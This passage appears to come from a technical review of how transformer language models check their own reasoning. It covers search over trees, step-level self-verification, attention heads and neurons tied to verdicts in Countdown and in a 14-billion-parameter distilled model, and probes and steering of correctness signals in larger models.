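A model can also fail because the facts it needs are spread over too many positions. Phua and colleagues studied this with star-shaped trees, in which one root has $k$ children. The model visits the children one by one and must recognise when it has visited them all. If it retrieves each visit correctly with probability $r$, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole check right with probability

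$$r^k$$

With $r = 0.99$, the predicted accuracy is 96% for four children, 53% for 64 and 28% for 128. The researchers estimated $r$ from the trees with four children and report that accuracy on larger trees followed the predicted exponential decay, except at 128 children. Listing the visited children at every return to the root made the check nearly perfect at every size, but with 64 children it lengthened the trace from 455 tokens to 7,402.

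Another experiment casts doubt on the formula. Models without any such list needed about 20 passes through the training data to reach 99% accuracy at $k = 64$, and finished with at least 99.9%. To match that final accuracy, the formula needs $r$ to be above 0.9999, which would give about 99.8% at $k = 128$. But even models with extra memory tokens scored below 2% at $k = 128$. The decay may therefore describe models partway through learning, and a separate obstacle may make the largest trees hard to learn.

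For Countdown, the formula predicts that the model should have little difficulty judging whether a result matches the target, because this check needs only those two numbers. Checking that an equation uses every given number exactly once requires more facts, so errors should become more common as puzzles include more numbers. No one has tested either prediction in the Countdown model.

### Remembering what has been tried

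Even when a model checks results without using its search history, it may need that history to choose what to try next. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed this choice mathematically. Their model explores a hidden tree in which every inner node has $k$ children and one leaf is the goal. At each step, the model receives the current node and a label marking that node as an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move down to a child or back up, and it receives a reward only for reaching the goal. The episode ends if it repeats a move at the same node.

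They first built a transformer by hand with two attention heads. One head looks up the moves already made at the current node and lowers their scores. The other reads the labels, favouring a move down at an inner node and a move up at a wrong leaf. With three children per node and illustrative weights, the scores are:

| Situation | Untried child | Tried child | Move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| inner node, two children tried | 1.3 | −13.7 | −4 |
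| inner node, all three tried | none left | −8.7 | −4 |
| wrong leaf | no children | no children | 4 |

At the inner node, the second head contributes 1.3 to each child and −4 to moving up. The first head divides a penalty of 30 equally among the moves already made, so each gets 15 after two moves and 10 after three. The model therefore tries the remaining child and goes up only when none is left.

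Yang and colleagues then proved that reinforcement learning can produce this mechanism from the final reward alone if training starts with trees one level deep and continues with trees two levels deep. After the first stage, the model fails on most deeper trees because it does not backtrack from an inner node after trying all its children. After the second stage, it also succeeds on deeper trees that it never trained on. The proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention matrices can take only certain forms.

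The environment supplies the labels, so this model learns how to respond to a label but not how to produce one. It does need the history to choose moves, though, because the right move at a node depends on which of the node's children it has already tried. Phua and colleagues' models could do without the history only because every step of their traces listed the alternatives already tried.

Countdown traces contain no such list, so blocking access to all earlier attempts would probably make the model repeat itself more often. It already repeats some combinations, perhaps because a repeat only uses up tokens, whereas in the theoretical model it ends the episode. The theory suggests that the Countdown model has other heads that attend to earlier attempts, and that switching them off would increase repetition without changing the verdicts. Researchers have not looked for these heads.

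### How accurate a check has to be

Even a check that ignores the history can make so many mistakes that a model performs better without it. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens and tests the result on transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters.

The models receive only the current position in a problem. In multiplication, this is an expression, which might change from 12 × 34 + 0 to 12 × 30 + 48 and then to 12 × 0 + 408. On numbers of six to eight digits, the 16-million-parameter model's accuracy was 65.9% when it received only the current position and 9.6% when it received the full history. After each step, the model labels the step right or wrong. If it rejects the step, it returns to the previous position and tries again, whereas an abort token discards the whole attempt.

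Suppose that the model proposes a right step with probability $\mu$, rejects a fraction $e_-$ of right steps and accepts a fraction $e_+$ of wrong ones. If it can retry as often as it likes, and each try is independent, its chance of solving a problem with $n$ steps is

$$\left(\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)\,e_+}\right)^n$$

Without checking, the chance is $\mu^n$. Checking improves on this exactly when

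$$e_- + e_+ < 1$$

which means that the check accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. It need not be a strong check.

With Yu and colleagues' example values of $\mu = 0.8$, $e_- = 0.3$ and $e_+ = 0.2$, the model proposes and accepts a right step 56% of the time and a wrong step 4% of the time. It rejects the remaining 40%. An accepted step is therefore right 93% of the time (0.56/0.60). Over ten steps, checking raises the chance of success from 11% to 50%, but it takes about 17 tries instead of ten. With a worse check, where $e_- = 0.6$ and $e_+ = 0.5$, an accepted step is right only 76% of the time, and the chance of success over ten steps falls to 7%.

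### Multiplication and Sudoku

Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to check their steps by training on labels from a rule-based program. This training also improved the steps themselves, even when the model did not use its checks. In the smallest model, accuracy on hard multiplication without checks rose from 2.0% to 52.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to check improves the model's internal representations.

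Checking steps during search raised the 16-million-parameter model's accuracy on hard multiplication from 65.2% to 76.7%, but lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 52.7% to 44.6%. The smallest model rejected 37.6% of correct steps and accepted 3.8% of incorrect ones. These error rates sum to 0.414, well below 1, so the formula predicts that checking would improve its accuracy.

The formula probably fails here because real retries are limited and not independent. The model stopped checking after 64 steps. In multiplication, its first try at a step used the most likely tokens, while later tries sampled more randomly, so the replacement for a wrongly rejected step was often likely to be worse. A model that gets a step wrong once may keep getting it wrong. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues allow for retries that get worse, which makes the condition for a guaranteed improvement stricter.

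The 16-million-parameter model solved 46.9% of Sudoku puzzles with 36 to 53 blanks without checks, and 57.9% with checks when it learned to label each cell separately. Letting it return to earlier positions after four rejections raised the figure to 70.7%. Returning to earlier positions did not help in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board can show a visible conflict, such as two 7s in one row, but an expression with a wrong running total looks like any other. Countdown is similar to multiplication, since comparing a miscalculated result with the target does not reveal the miscalculation.

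### Reinforcement learning made the checks more lenient

Yu and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect on hard problems for models that gave each step a single label. The last column is the difference in accuracy between using the checks and ignoring them.

| Model and task | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Accuracy with checks | Gain from checks, in points |
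|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million, multiplication | 2.4% → 55.5% | 23.6% → 1.8% | 62.2% → 77.0% | 5.3 → 3.4 |
| 16 million, multiplication | 1.4% → 9.3% | 13.9% → 1.1% | 76.7% → 81.1% | 11.5 → 5.9 |
| 4 million, Sudoku | 41.3% → 70.0% | 1.9% → 1.4% | 46.3% → 53.8% | 5.4 → 9.9 |
| 16 million, Sudoku | 50.5% → 75.8% | 4.3% → 4.3% | 53.1% → 58.0% | 3.0 → 6.3 |

In multiplication, the models came to reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones. A check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is right by $(1-e_-)/e_+$, where $e_-$ is the rate of false rejections and $e_+$ is the rate of false acceptances. For the 4-million-parameter model, this factor fell from about 32 to 1.8, so the check lost most of its power to filter out mistakes. Accuracy still rose because the steps improved. Yu and colleagues argue that false rejections use up a limited number of steps, and that a model can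 avoid them by accepting more steps without learning to judge them better. In Sudoku, the checks became more useful even though the models accepted more wrong steps.

Before reinforcement learning, the 16-million-parameter model rejected 86.4% of correct steps on numbers of nine or ten digits, which were longer than any in training. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 39.3%, but the model then accepted 80.3% of wrong steps, so the two error rates added up to more than 100%. Accuracy remained below 2%.

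In another experiment, the models could choose whether to check a step. Reinforcement learning made the 4-million-parameter model check multiplication much more often, especially on hard problems, but only when it sampled its training answers at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied. To find out how errors affect this choice, the researchers replaced the model's labels with correct ones, then added random errors at fixed rates. They compared two conditions, both of which let 10% of wrong steps pass. When 10% of right steps were rejected, the model came to check 59.8% of its steps. When 40% were rejected, it stopped checking altogether, even though, according to the formula, such a check still helps a model with unlimited retries.

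### Which mistake costs more

The harm from a false rejection depends on whether the search can return to the rejected branch. Phua and colleagues measured this harm by adding random errors to a perfect detector of dead ends. When the detector wrongly rejected 10% of viable states, the search solved 88.6% of problems, and at 30% it solved only 17.4%. When the detector instead missed half of the dead ends, the search still solved 100% of problems. The search could not return to a wrongly rejected branch, but it eventually backed out of dead ends that the detector had missed.

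Countdown reverses much of this. The model can write a rejected equation again if it has enough tokens left, but a false "(this works)" normally ends the search with a wrong answer. Most attempts also fail, which gives the model many chances to make that mistake. Suppose that one attempt in eight is right and that the model can retry freely. If it rejects no right results but accepts 20% of wrong ones, the formula with $n = 1$ gives

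$$\frac{0.125}{0.125 + 0.875 \times 0.2} \approx 0.42$$

so fewer than half of its submitted equations would be correct. With the two error rates exchanged, every submitted equation would be correct.

If Yu and colleagues' multiplication results hold for Countdown, reinforcement learning should have made the Countdown model more likely to accept its own results. The calculation suggests the opposite, because false acceptances lose far more reward in Countdown than in a task where most steps are right. Neither prediction has been tested. Researchers could compare the two error rates in the Countdown model and its base model on the same written attempts. They could also corrupt some correct verdicts during training to see whether the model stops writing verdicts once too many of them reject a solution.

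## The same components in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model

Lee and colleagues also looked for the same components in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger, general-purpose reasoning model. It has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, for a total of 1,920 heads.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek made the 14B model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, which is from the same family as the Countdown model's base, for two or three epochs on 800,000 samples. The 14B model learned to write checks by imitating reasoning from the larger R1 model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not run reinforcement learning on the models it distilled from R1.

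Lee and colleagues also prompted the 14B model with five solved puzzles before each new puzzle, so that it would write in the Countdown model's layout. Without these examples, a script could not easily have found the model's verdicts. The test therefore shows how the model checks its work in this layout, which may differ from how it checks in its own prose. They had used the same five-example prompt on the 3-billion-parameter base model, where target-attending heads already mattered before any reinforcement learning. A resemblance in the 14B model could likewise date from pretraining, and testing Qwen2.5-14B before distillation would have shown whether it does.

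### Carrying the probe direction across

To find success and failure neurons, Lee and colleagues needed a "solved" direction for the larger model. They got it by converting the Countdown model's probe with Emb2Emb, although the larger model's written verdicts could have served as labels for training a new probe. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) had introduced Emb2Emb for converting steering vectors.

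Hidden states have 2,048 entries in the small model and 5,120 in the large one, so a direction from one cannot simply be added to the other. But both models have a vector for each token in their vocabularies. Emb2Emb takes 100,000 tokens and finds the matrix $T$ that best turns the small model's token vectors $u_i$ into the large model's vectors $u_i'$. It then applies the same matrix to the probe direction $w$:

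$$T = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{i=1}^{100{,}000} \lVert T u_i - u_i' \rVert^2, \qquad w' = T w$$

If $w$ is roughly a mixture of the vectors for "exactly" and "yes", then $w'$ is roughly the same mixture of the larger model's vectors for those words. Because the layers share a running sum, a direction that favours a word at the output can also favour it from earlier layers.

Lee, Weber and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 and GPT-2. For behaviors such as refusal and flattery, vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly steered the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. The team did not test Qwen models or use a converted direction as a classifier. The method depends on the two models' vocabularies having similar geometry, which the Gemma 2 models mostly lacked.

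A probe may need a different conversion from a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain that a steering vector is a movement of the hidden state, so a map from model A to model B carries it forward. A probe turns a hidden state into a score. To keep that score, one has to map B's hidden state back to A and apply the old probe there, which amounts to using the transpose of the reverse map:

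$$w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\, w_A$$

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and the larger model stores the first as $2a$. The small model's probe is (1, 1), so its score is $a + b$. Applying the same map to the probe gives (2, 1), and the score becomes $4a + b$, which weights $a$ four times as heavily as before. The transpose rule gives (½, 1), which restores $a + b$. The two rules agree when the map only rotates the space.

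Sadeghi and Becker measured the difference on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A probe converted with the transpose rule kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A probe carried forward kept 62 to 87% when the target was Llama or Qwen, and at most 17% when the target was Gemma.

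Lee and colleagues mapped their probe forward, but their use of it calls for the transpose rule, because the product of a neuron's output vector and the probe measures how far the neuron moves the probe's score. The resulting error may be small between two Qwen models. Reporting how well the converted probe separates right results from wrong ones would have settled this, but they do not report it.

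Directions can transfer between models of different sizes within one family. *VERS* (2026) takes a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and maps it into larger Qwen3 models. The mapped direction shortened their reasoning and reduced the paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2, and probes between a different pair of models. Both studies fitted their maps to hidden states, whereas Emb2Emb uses only the vocabulary.

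### Neurons for "equal" and "not"

Lee and colleagues list 14 neurons they found with the converted probe. The table below shows seven of them, grouped by their words. Italics again mark translations from Chinese.

| Neuron | Group | Words promoted |
|---|---|---|
| (32, 497) | success | successes, succeeded, favorable |
| (37, 5399) | success | equal, equals, *same* |
| (30, 10150) | success | *no problem*, .NoError, harmless |
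| (31, 5164) | failure | fails, *did not*, *not enough* |
| (37, 7636) | failure | *inappropriate*, *insufficient*, *cannot reach* |
| (46, 12380) | failure | neither, none, nobody |
| (44, 12793) | failure | "not" in seven languages, among them German, Russian and Dutch |

The neuron for "equal" would be useful for comparing two numbers. Some of the failure neurons look more like general negation neurons. One of them promotes "not" in seven languages and presumably responds to much besides failed sums. The larger model lacks the small model's split between English for success and Chinese for failure. Chinese accounts for 21 of the 35 words listed for the success neurons and 25 of the 47 for the failure neurons.

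Lee and colleagues take these neurons as a hint that the larger model has similar verification subspaces. The hint is weak because the method makes such a result likely. Emb2Emb preserves a direction's relation to words, and the small model's direction was already close to "exactly" and "yes". A search for the neurons closest to the converted direction will tend to return neurons that promote words of approval, and any large language model probably has some. It would count as evidence if these neurons responded differently to right and wrong results, but Lee and colleagues don't report the neurons' activations.

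### Removing 552 heads

The first step of the head experiments again selects heads by their attention to the target, so it does not depend on the converted probe. Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold from 10% to 5% to allow for the longer prompt. This selected 552 heads, or 29% of the model's heads, compared with 6% in the Countdown model.

They then ranked these heads by how strongly their weights should excite the success neurons, and looked for a smaller set that was enough to disrupt the verdict. That set had 351 heads, about 18% of the heads in the network. In the Countdown model, three heads (about 0.5%) were enough.

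With either set switched off, the model usually rejected a correct result and then corrected itself. In the printed example, it writes "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues count this as a partial success and include such cases in the near-perfect rate they report for the 351 heads. Switching off the smaller set also worked better than switching off the larger set that contains it.

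The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 10%, the intervention succeeded fully in only 0.4% of cases and partially in 25%, so about three-quarters of the correct results still got a correct verdict. At 2.5%, the model abandoned the layout much more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 10% threshold leaves too many useful heads active, while the 2.5% threshold removes too many heads of all kinds. Both explanations are plausible, but the main result comes from the only one of the three thresholds that worked.

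### Why the model says "Wait"

Lee and colleagues take the self-corrections as a hint that the larger model has a larger verification circuit, in which other components detect the match after the target-attending heads fail to signal it.

A simpler explanation, which also applies to the Countdown model's partial successes, is that the same heads could have done the check later, without any backup. Lee and colleagues' description implies that they again switched the heads off only when a verdict was due. If so, all 351 were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait". The correction also restates the sum and the 62, so those heads could compare the 62 with the target again.

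The word itself may come from the model's training. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how well models correct errors in their own output. Qwen3-14B scored 0.117 with its reasoning mode off, 0.868 when the researchers appended "Wait" to the error, and 0.843 with its reasoning mode on. The paper attributes part of reasoning models' advantage to training on text that corrects errors. The distilled model learned from R1's reasoning, and R1's developers had highlighted this kind of interruption. The Countdown model's fixed layout leaves no room for such interruptions, though that model also sometimes submitted an equation it had just rejected. The 14B model's many partial successes may therefore reflect its writing style more than its method of checking.

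Keeping the heads off for the rest of the response would distinguish between these explanations. If the model still corrected itself in readable text, something other than the 351 heads would have to be able to detect the match.

### A larger circuit, a loose rule or general damage

Backup routes are well documented in smaller models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied them in GPT-2 on the sentence task with John and Mary. Switching off the three main heads that supply the right name lowers its lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. The 10% result would fit a similar arrangement in the 14B model, with weakly attending heads compensating for the loss of the strong ones, but it would also fit a circuit that relied on weakly attending heads from the start.

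Gong and colleagues' method can distinguish the two. It measures how much a head $u$ matters before and after the main set $S$ is gone:

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathrm{effect}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathrm{effect}(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

A backup head has little effect while the main heads work and a large effect once they are removed. For the 14B model, $S$ would be the heads above the 10% threshold, and the candidate backups would include those between 5 and 10%. But an increase in a head's effect would not by itself prove that the head is a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from heads that were already opposing the removed ones in the intact model.

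A selection rule that is too loose could also explain the large numbers. Attention shares do not shrink evenly as a prompt grows. Suppose that a head gives the target $a$ times the weight of each of $n$ other tokens, so that the target's share is

$$\frac{a}{a+n}$$

If five examples lengthen the text from 200 to 2,000 tokens, a head that gave the target 10% of its attention now gives it 1.1%, while a head that gave it 90% still gives it 47%. Halving the threshold cannot correct for both changes. Even in a long text, 29% of the heads pass a 5% test, which is surprising. Many of them may help continue the examples' pattern, in which the target follows every "not".

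The figure of 351 heads says little about the size of the circuit in any case. It records how far down the ranking the search had to go before the intervention worked. Suppose that only two heads really had to be off, and that the ranking placed them at random among the 552. The search would then stop, on average, after

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 553 \approx 369$$

heads. The ranking was probably better than random, but it relies on the converted probe as well as on a score that was already unreliable in the small model. The comparison between 18% and 0.5% of the heads therefore can't show that verification is more spread out in the larger model. Turning the 351 heads back on one at a time, and leaving on each one that made no difference, would give a much better estimate.

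The most serious worry is general damage to the model. Removing a few random heads usually does little harm. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on school mathematics problems by about 6%, compared with 41% for the five most important heads. But five heads are only 0.5% of that model's heads, and removing 18 or 29% could have a quite different effect. Damage could also easily be mistaken for a successful intervention, because a model that can no longer make the comparison may output "not" by default, as the Countdown model may also have done.

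Very severe damage seems unlikely, since the model still writes a well-formed rejection and then a coherent correction. Removing fewer heads also gave a better result, which suggests that the number removed isn't all that matters. But the smaller set came from a search for high success rates, and removing the other 201 heads may have caused more broken responses, which count as neither full nor partial successes.

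Lee and colleagues ran baselines with 552 and 351 random heads and plot the results beside the main ones, but they do not discuss the baselines or give their success rates. The baselines are also less clean than in the small model. Unless the draw excluded target-attending heads, about 159 of the 552 random heads would have been target-attending (552 × 552 ÷ 1,920).

The most useful control would be a set of 351 heads that do not attend to the target but come from the same layers as the target-attending heads and disturb the model's other predictions as much. Gong and colleagues built a control of this kind by searching 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the real trio in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing the real trio revealed the known backups, but removing the matched trios did not. If turning off a matched set in the 14B model produced just as many false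 rejections, general damage would explain the result. If it produced few, the target-attending heads would have a specific role, and turning them back on one by one would show whether the model needs hundreds of them or only a handful.

Lee and colleagues could test the effect of the long prompt separately, and with less compute, by applying the 5% rule to the 3-billion-parameter base model with the same five examples. If nearly a third of its heads also passed, the prompt would be inflating the count, and model size would have little effect on it.

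## Checking in larger models when the prompt does not contain the answer

Most questions people ask a reasoning model do not contain the answer. If a user asks for 17 × 24 and the model writes 398, the correct product, 408, appears nowhere in the text. An attention head that looks for earlier copies of a number therefore finds no target in the prompt. It may instead find another 398 that the model wrote a few lines earlier, and that match would count in favour of the wrong answer.

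Lee and colleagues call checking an answer that the prompt does not contain prior-based verification. Attention cannot retrieve something to compare the answer with from the text, as it can in the context-based verification of Countdown, so the model has to produce it from what it learned in training, for example by multiplying again, estimating or recalling a rule. A simple rule may not be enough. If two numbers end in 7 and 4, their product must end in 8, but so does a wrong answer such as 398. Lee and colleagues speculate that similar subspaces serve both kinds of verification, and say it is less obvious where they would show up in the prior-based kind.

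Many real checks involve both computing an answer and matching numbers. A model that writes "let me double-check" and multiplies again has two products in its text, and it can compare them as it would compare a result with a target in the prompt. A number-matching head can therefore take part in almost any check, but only after another part of the network has supplied the number to match.

Several studies have searched general models for heads, directions or layers connected with checking. The models range from 1.5 billion parameters, half the size of the Countdown model, to about 120 billion.

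### Heads that match two written numbers

*The Validation Gap* shows that models use number-matching heads in a task with no target. Four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters had to judge short worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers put a wrong number between 10 and 19 into the sum, the concluding sentence or both. A model got credit only if it called the wrong solution invalid and the error-free version valid. When the wrong number appeared in only one place, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 60%, and its mathematics version scored about 99%.

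Head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B is one of the consistency heads. This model reads numbers digit by digit, as the Countdown model does, and the head links each digit of the conclusion to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two match. If one number is 13 and the other is 16, it links the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. The comparison therefore takes place in the attention pattern itself, which is one of the two designs that Lee and colleagues' experiments could not tell apart. A smaller relative of the Countdown model evidently has heads that work this way, which makes it more plausible that the three heads in layer 17 do too, but does not show that they do.

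When the same wrong number appeared in both places, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell to 12.39%. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with outputs from a prompt where only the sum was wrong, and the model began to detect the error. As a control, they replaced the outputs of six other heads chosen at random.

All four models predicted the correct sums every time when they had to complete the equation. The difficulty seems to be that they compute the sum too late for the consistency heads to use it. A linear probe could read the correct sum only from the higher layers, while the consistency heads are in the lower and middle ones. A head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have produced, at its own position or an earlier one, so it cannot use a sum that becomes available near layer 22.

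To test this, the researchers took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit while processing the first, so the late hidden state there probably contains the correct second digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. A general bias towards "invalid" could not easily explain the gain, because the model also had to accept the correct solutions.

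If this account is right, it suggests one reason why writing out a second calculation could help a model check its work. Once the model has written a number, that number enters the network again at the first layer, where every head can use it. Writing the number would then do what the researchers did by hand. *The Validation Gap* does not test this, since its models judged solutions given to them and did no reasoning of their own.

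### Heads that predict checking

A head could influence whether a model starts a written check, even if the head compares no numbers. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for heads connected with checking and similar behaviors in ordinary reasoning text. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 500 competition problems and split its reasoning into steps at the blank lines. They called a step "non-linear" if it contained a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify". For each head, they trained a linear probe to recognise non-linear steps from the head's output at the end of the step. Probes on the best heads exceeded 85% accuracy, while probes at random tokens stayed near chance.

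The team intervened on the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes. After each step, they subtracted a multiple of each head's average output on non-linear steps. In one example, this shortened the reasoning from 17 steps to 12, while adding the average lengthened it to 45. The model reached the right answer all three times. Across 100 problems, the average number of steps, usually about 23, rose or fell with the strength of the intervention. Intervening in the same way on the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes hardly changed it.

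These heads have some influence on whether the model rechecks its work, but the keyword list includes both checks ("Let me verify") and changes of approach ("Alternatively"), so the heads may have as much to do with changing approach as with checking. The probes also read the end of a step, after the model has written the keyword, so a head could score well just by attending to the word "Wait". More importantly, starting a check is different from deciding its outcome. In Countdown, the equivalent heads would affect whether the model writes a bracket after its result, while the heads in layer 17 affect whether the bracket contains "this" or "not".

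The accurate heads and the control heads probably differ in depth as well as in what they encode, because accurate heads are more common in the deeper layers. Choosing control heads from the same layers as the accurate heads would remove that difference and make the control stronger.

For practical use, Zhang, Wu and colleagues developed CREST, a method that removes the non-linear direction from a head's output without changing the output vector's length. It worked best on about 38% of the heads, which is a very different finding from three heads out of 576. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it cut the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's average response from 4,020 tokens to 2,661, while accuracy went from 91.6% to 92.4%. Many of the steps it suppressed were therefore probably unnecessary.

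### Heads that carry a correctness direction to the output

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found a much smaller set of influential heads. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 12B to answer mathematics problems without explanation, and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they took the direction $\theta$ from its average output before wrong answers to its average output before right ones.

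Most heads have such a direction, but moving a head along it need not change what the model writes. To find heads for which it does, they computed a score from the weights:

$$s = \left(\sigma\, W_O\, \theta\right) \cdot \left(W_U^{\top}\, \Delta p\right)$$

The first bracket is what the head would add to the hidden state if its output moved by one standard deviation $\sigma$ along $\theta$. In the second, $\Delta p$ is how much more often each token begins a right answer than a wrong one, and $W_U$ is the output layer's matrix. The product is large when the head pushes the model towards tokens that tend to begin right answers. It changes sign if the head's effect reverses, but the score Lee and colleagues used to rank heads mostly does not.

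Steering the eight highest-scoring heads in a narrow band of late layers raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 66.8% to 83.7%. Qwen's rose from 76.2% to 89.8%. In a separate test on Llama, the best head gave 10.0 of the 18.7 points gained with all eight.

| Intervention on Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.8% | 65.0% |
| chosen heads, correctness direction | 45.0% | 82.9% |
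| random heads from the same layers, correctness direction | 41.1% | no test |
| chosen heads, random direction | 39.7% | no test |
| chosen heads, reversed direction | no test | 46.8% |

The controls show that both the heads and the direction matter. But the direction is read before the model has written an answer to check, so it predicts whether the model will succeed instead of verifying an answer.

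Much of the gain from steering probably comes from the model working the problem out. Right answers often begin with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. A steered model is more likely to write a short derivation instead of stating a number at once, and Llama's average response on GSM8K grew from 93 tokens to 143. In the comparison of layer bands, the pushes were about 16 standard deviations for Llama and 26 for Qwen, far beyond the usual range of a head's output.

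An older method chooses heads by how well a probe can predict correctness from them. Steering those heads lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%. This failure may be the most useful result for research on verification, because it shows that a head can contain a clear correctness signal and still be a poor place to intervene. The student project found the same for the hidden states of a small Countdown model.

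### A correctness signal at intermediate answers

COMPASS reads its signal before the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal at the intermediate answers that a model reaches while it reasons. They studied five distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning. They split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "double-check", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and compare it with the true one. They trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the part. The probes could have one hidden layer, but many of the best ones were linear.

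These labels make the test stricter than in Countdown, because they record whether an answer is actually correct, while Lee and colleagues' labels record the verdict the model went on to write. On new problems of the kind they were trained on, most probes reached an AUROC above 0.7. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model passed 0.9 on AIME problems, while the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 0.67 on logic puzzles.

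For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers also tried each probe on other kinds of problem. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The table gives the AUROC:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on school word problems works almost as well on MATH, but does little better than guessing on logic puzzles. A probe trained on logic puzzles transfers better to mathematics, but its probabilities become unreliable and were off by an average of 0.31 on AIME. All four datasets may share some of the signal, but the table gives little evidence that a single direction represents "correct" in every subject.

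A probe could also do well without any check having taken place, by recognising how hard the problem is, since intermediate answers tend to be right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones. This could partly explain why correctness is somewhat predictable before the model has written the answer. On MATH, the Llama model's probe reached 79% accuracy at the end of a part and was already at about 65% a tenth of the way through. (Accuracy is a poor measure here, because about 77% of that model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct.) The objection applies less to the Countdown probe, because a typical Countdown trace contains several failures and one success on the same puzzle, and the puzzle's difficulty cannot distinguish them. Scoring the general models' probes only on problems with both right and wrong intermediate answers would make the two results easier to compare.

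Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal, because a probe did much worse on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on the reasoning model. But the ordinary model's hidden states came from its own short solutions, while the reasoning model's came from long ones with many intermediate answers. Running both models on the same text would show how much of the difference in probe performance comes from training.

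The researchers then used the probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning, accepting the first intermediate answer to which the probe gave a probability above 0.85. With this rule, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end, and it wrote about 24% fewer tokens. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% using the probe.

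They conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but do not use it efficiently. The experiment supports the claim that an outside program can use this signal, but they did not change the hidden states to test whether the model itself uses it. A model might continue after a right answer because it ignores the signal, or because it uses the signal but has learned to check twice.

### Errors that models correct without saying so

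In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) intervened by having GPT-5 write faulty reasoning for each problem, with a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6, and making the tested model continue from it. In one case, the model carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, ended its reasoning, and then gave the correct answer, $18.

On GSM8K problems with an inserted error, three distilled R1 models recovered silently in 55 to 78% of cases, reaching a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but giving the right answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500, silent recoveries made up 41 to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected itself within its reasoning in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH-500 cases.

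One of the three models is the 14-billion-parameter model in which Lee and colleagues switched off hundreds of heads. In the Countdown layout, it often wrote "Wait" and reversed its false verdict, but here it seldom commented on the mistake. How often a model openly corrects itself is evidently a poor guide to how many errors it can overcome.

Models rarely recover from their own errors in this way. On the original GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time. It then gave the right answer in 1.9% of all cases, or about one in nine of those errors. The difference makes sense if correction depends on knowledge. A model that can easily add 3 and 4 has the knowledge to correct someone else's wrong sum, but its own mistakes tend to come from steps that are hard for it.

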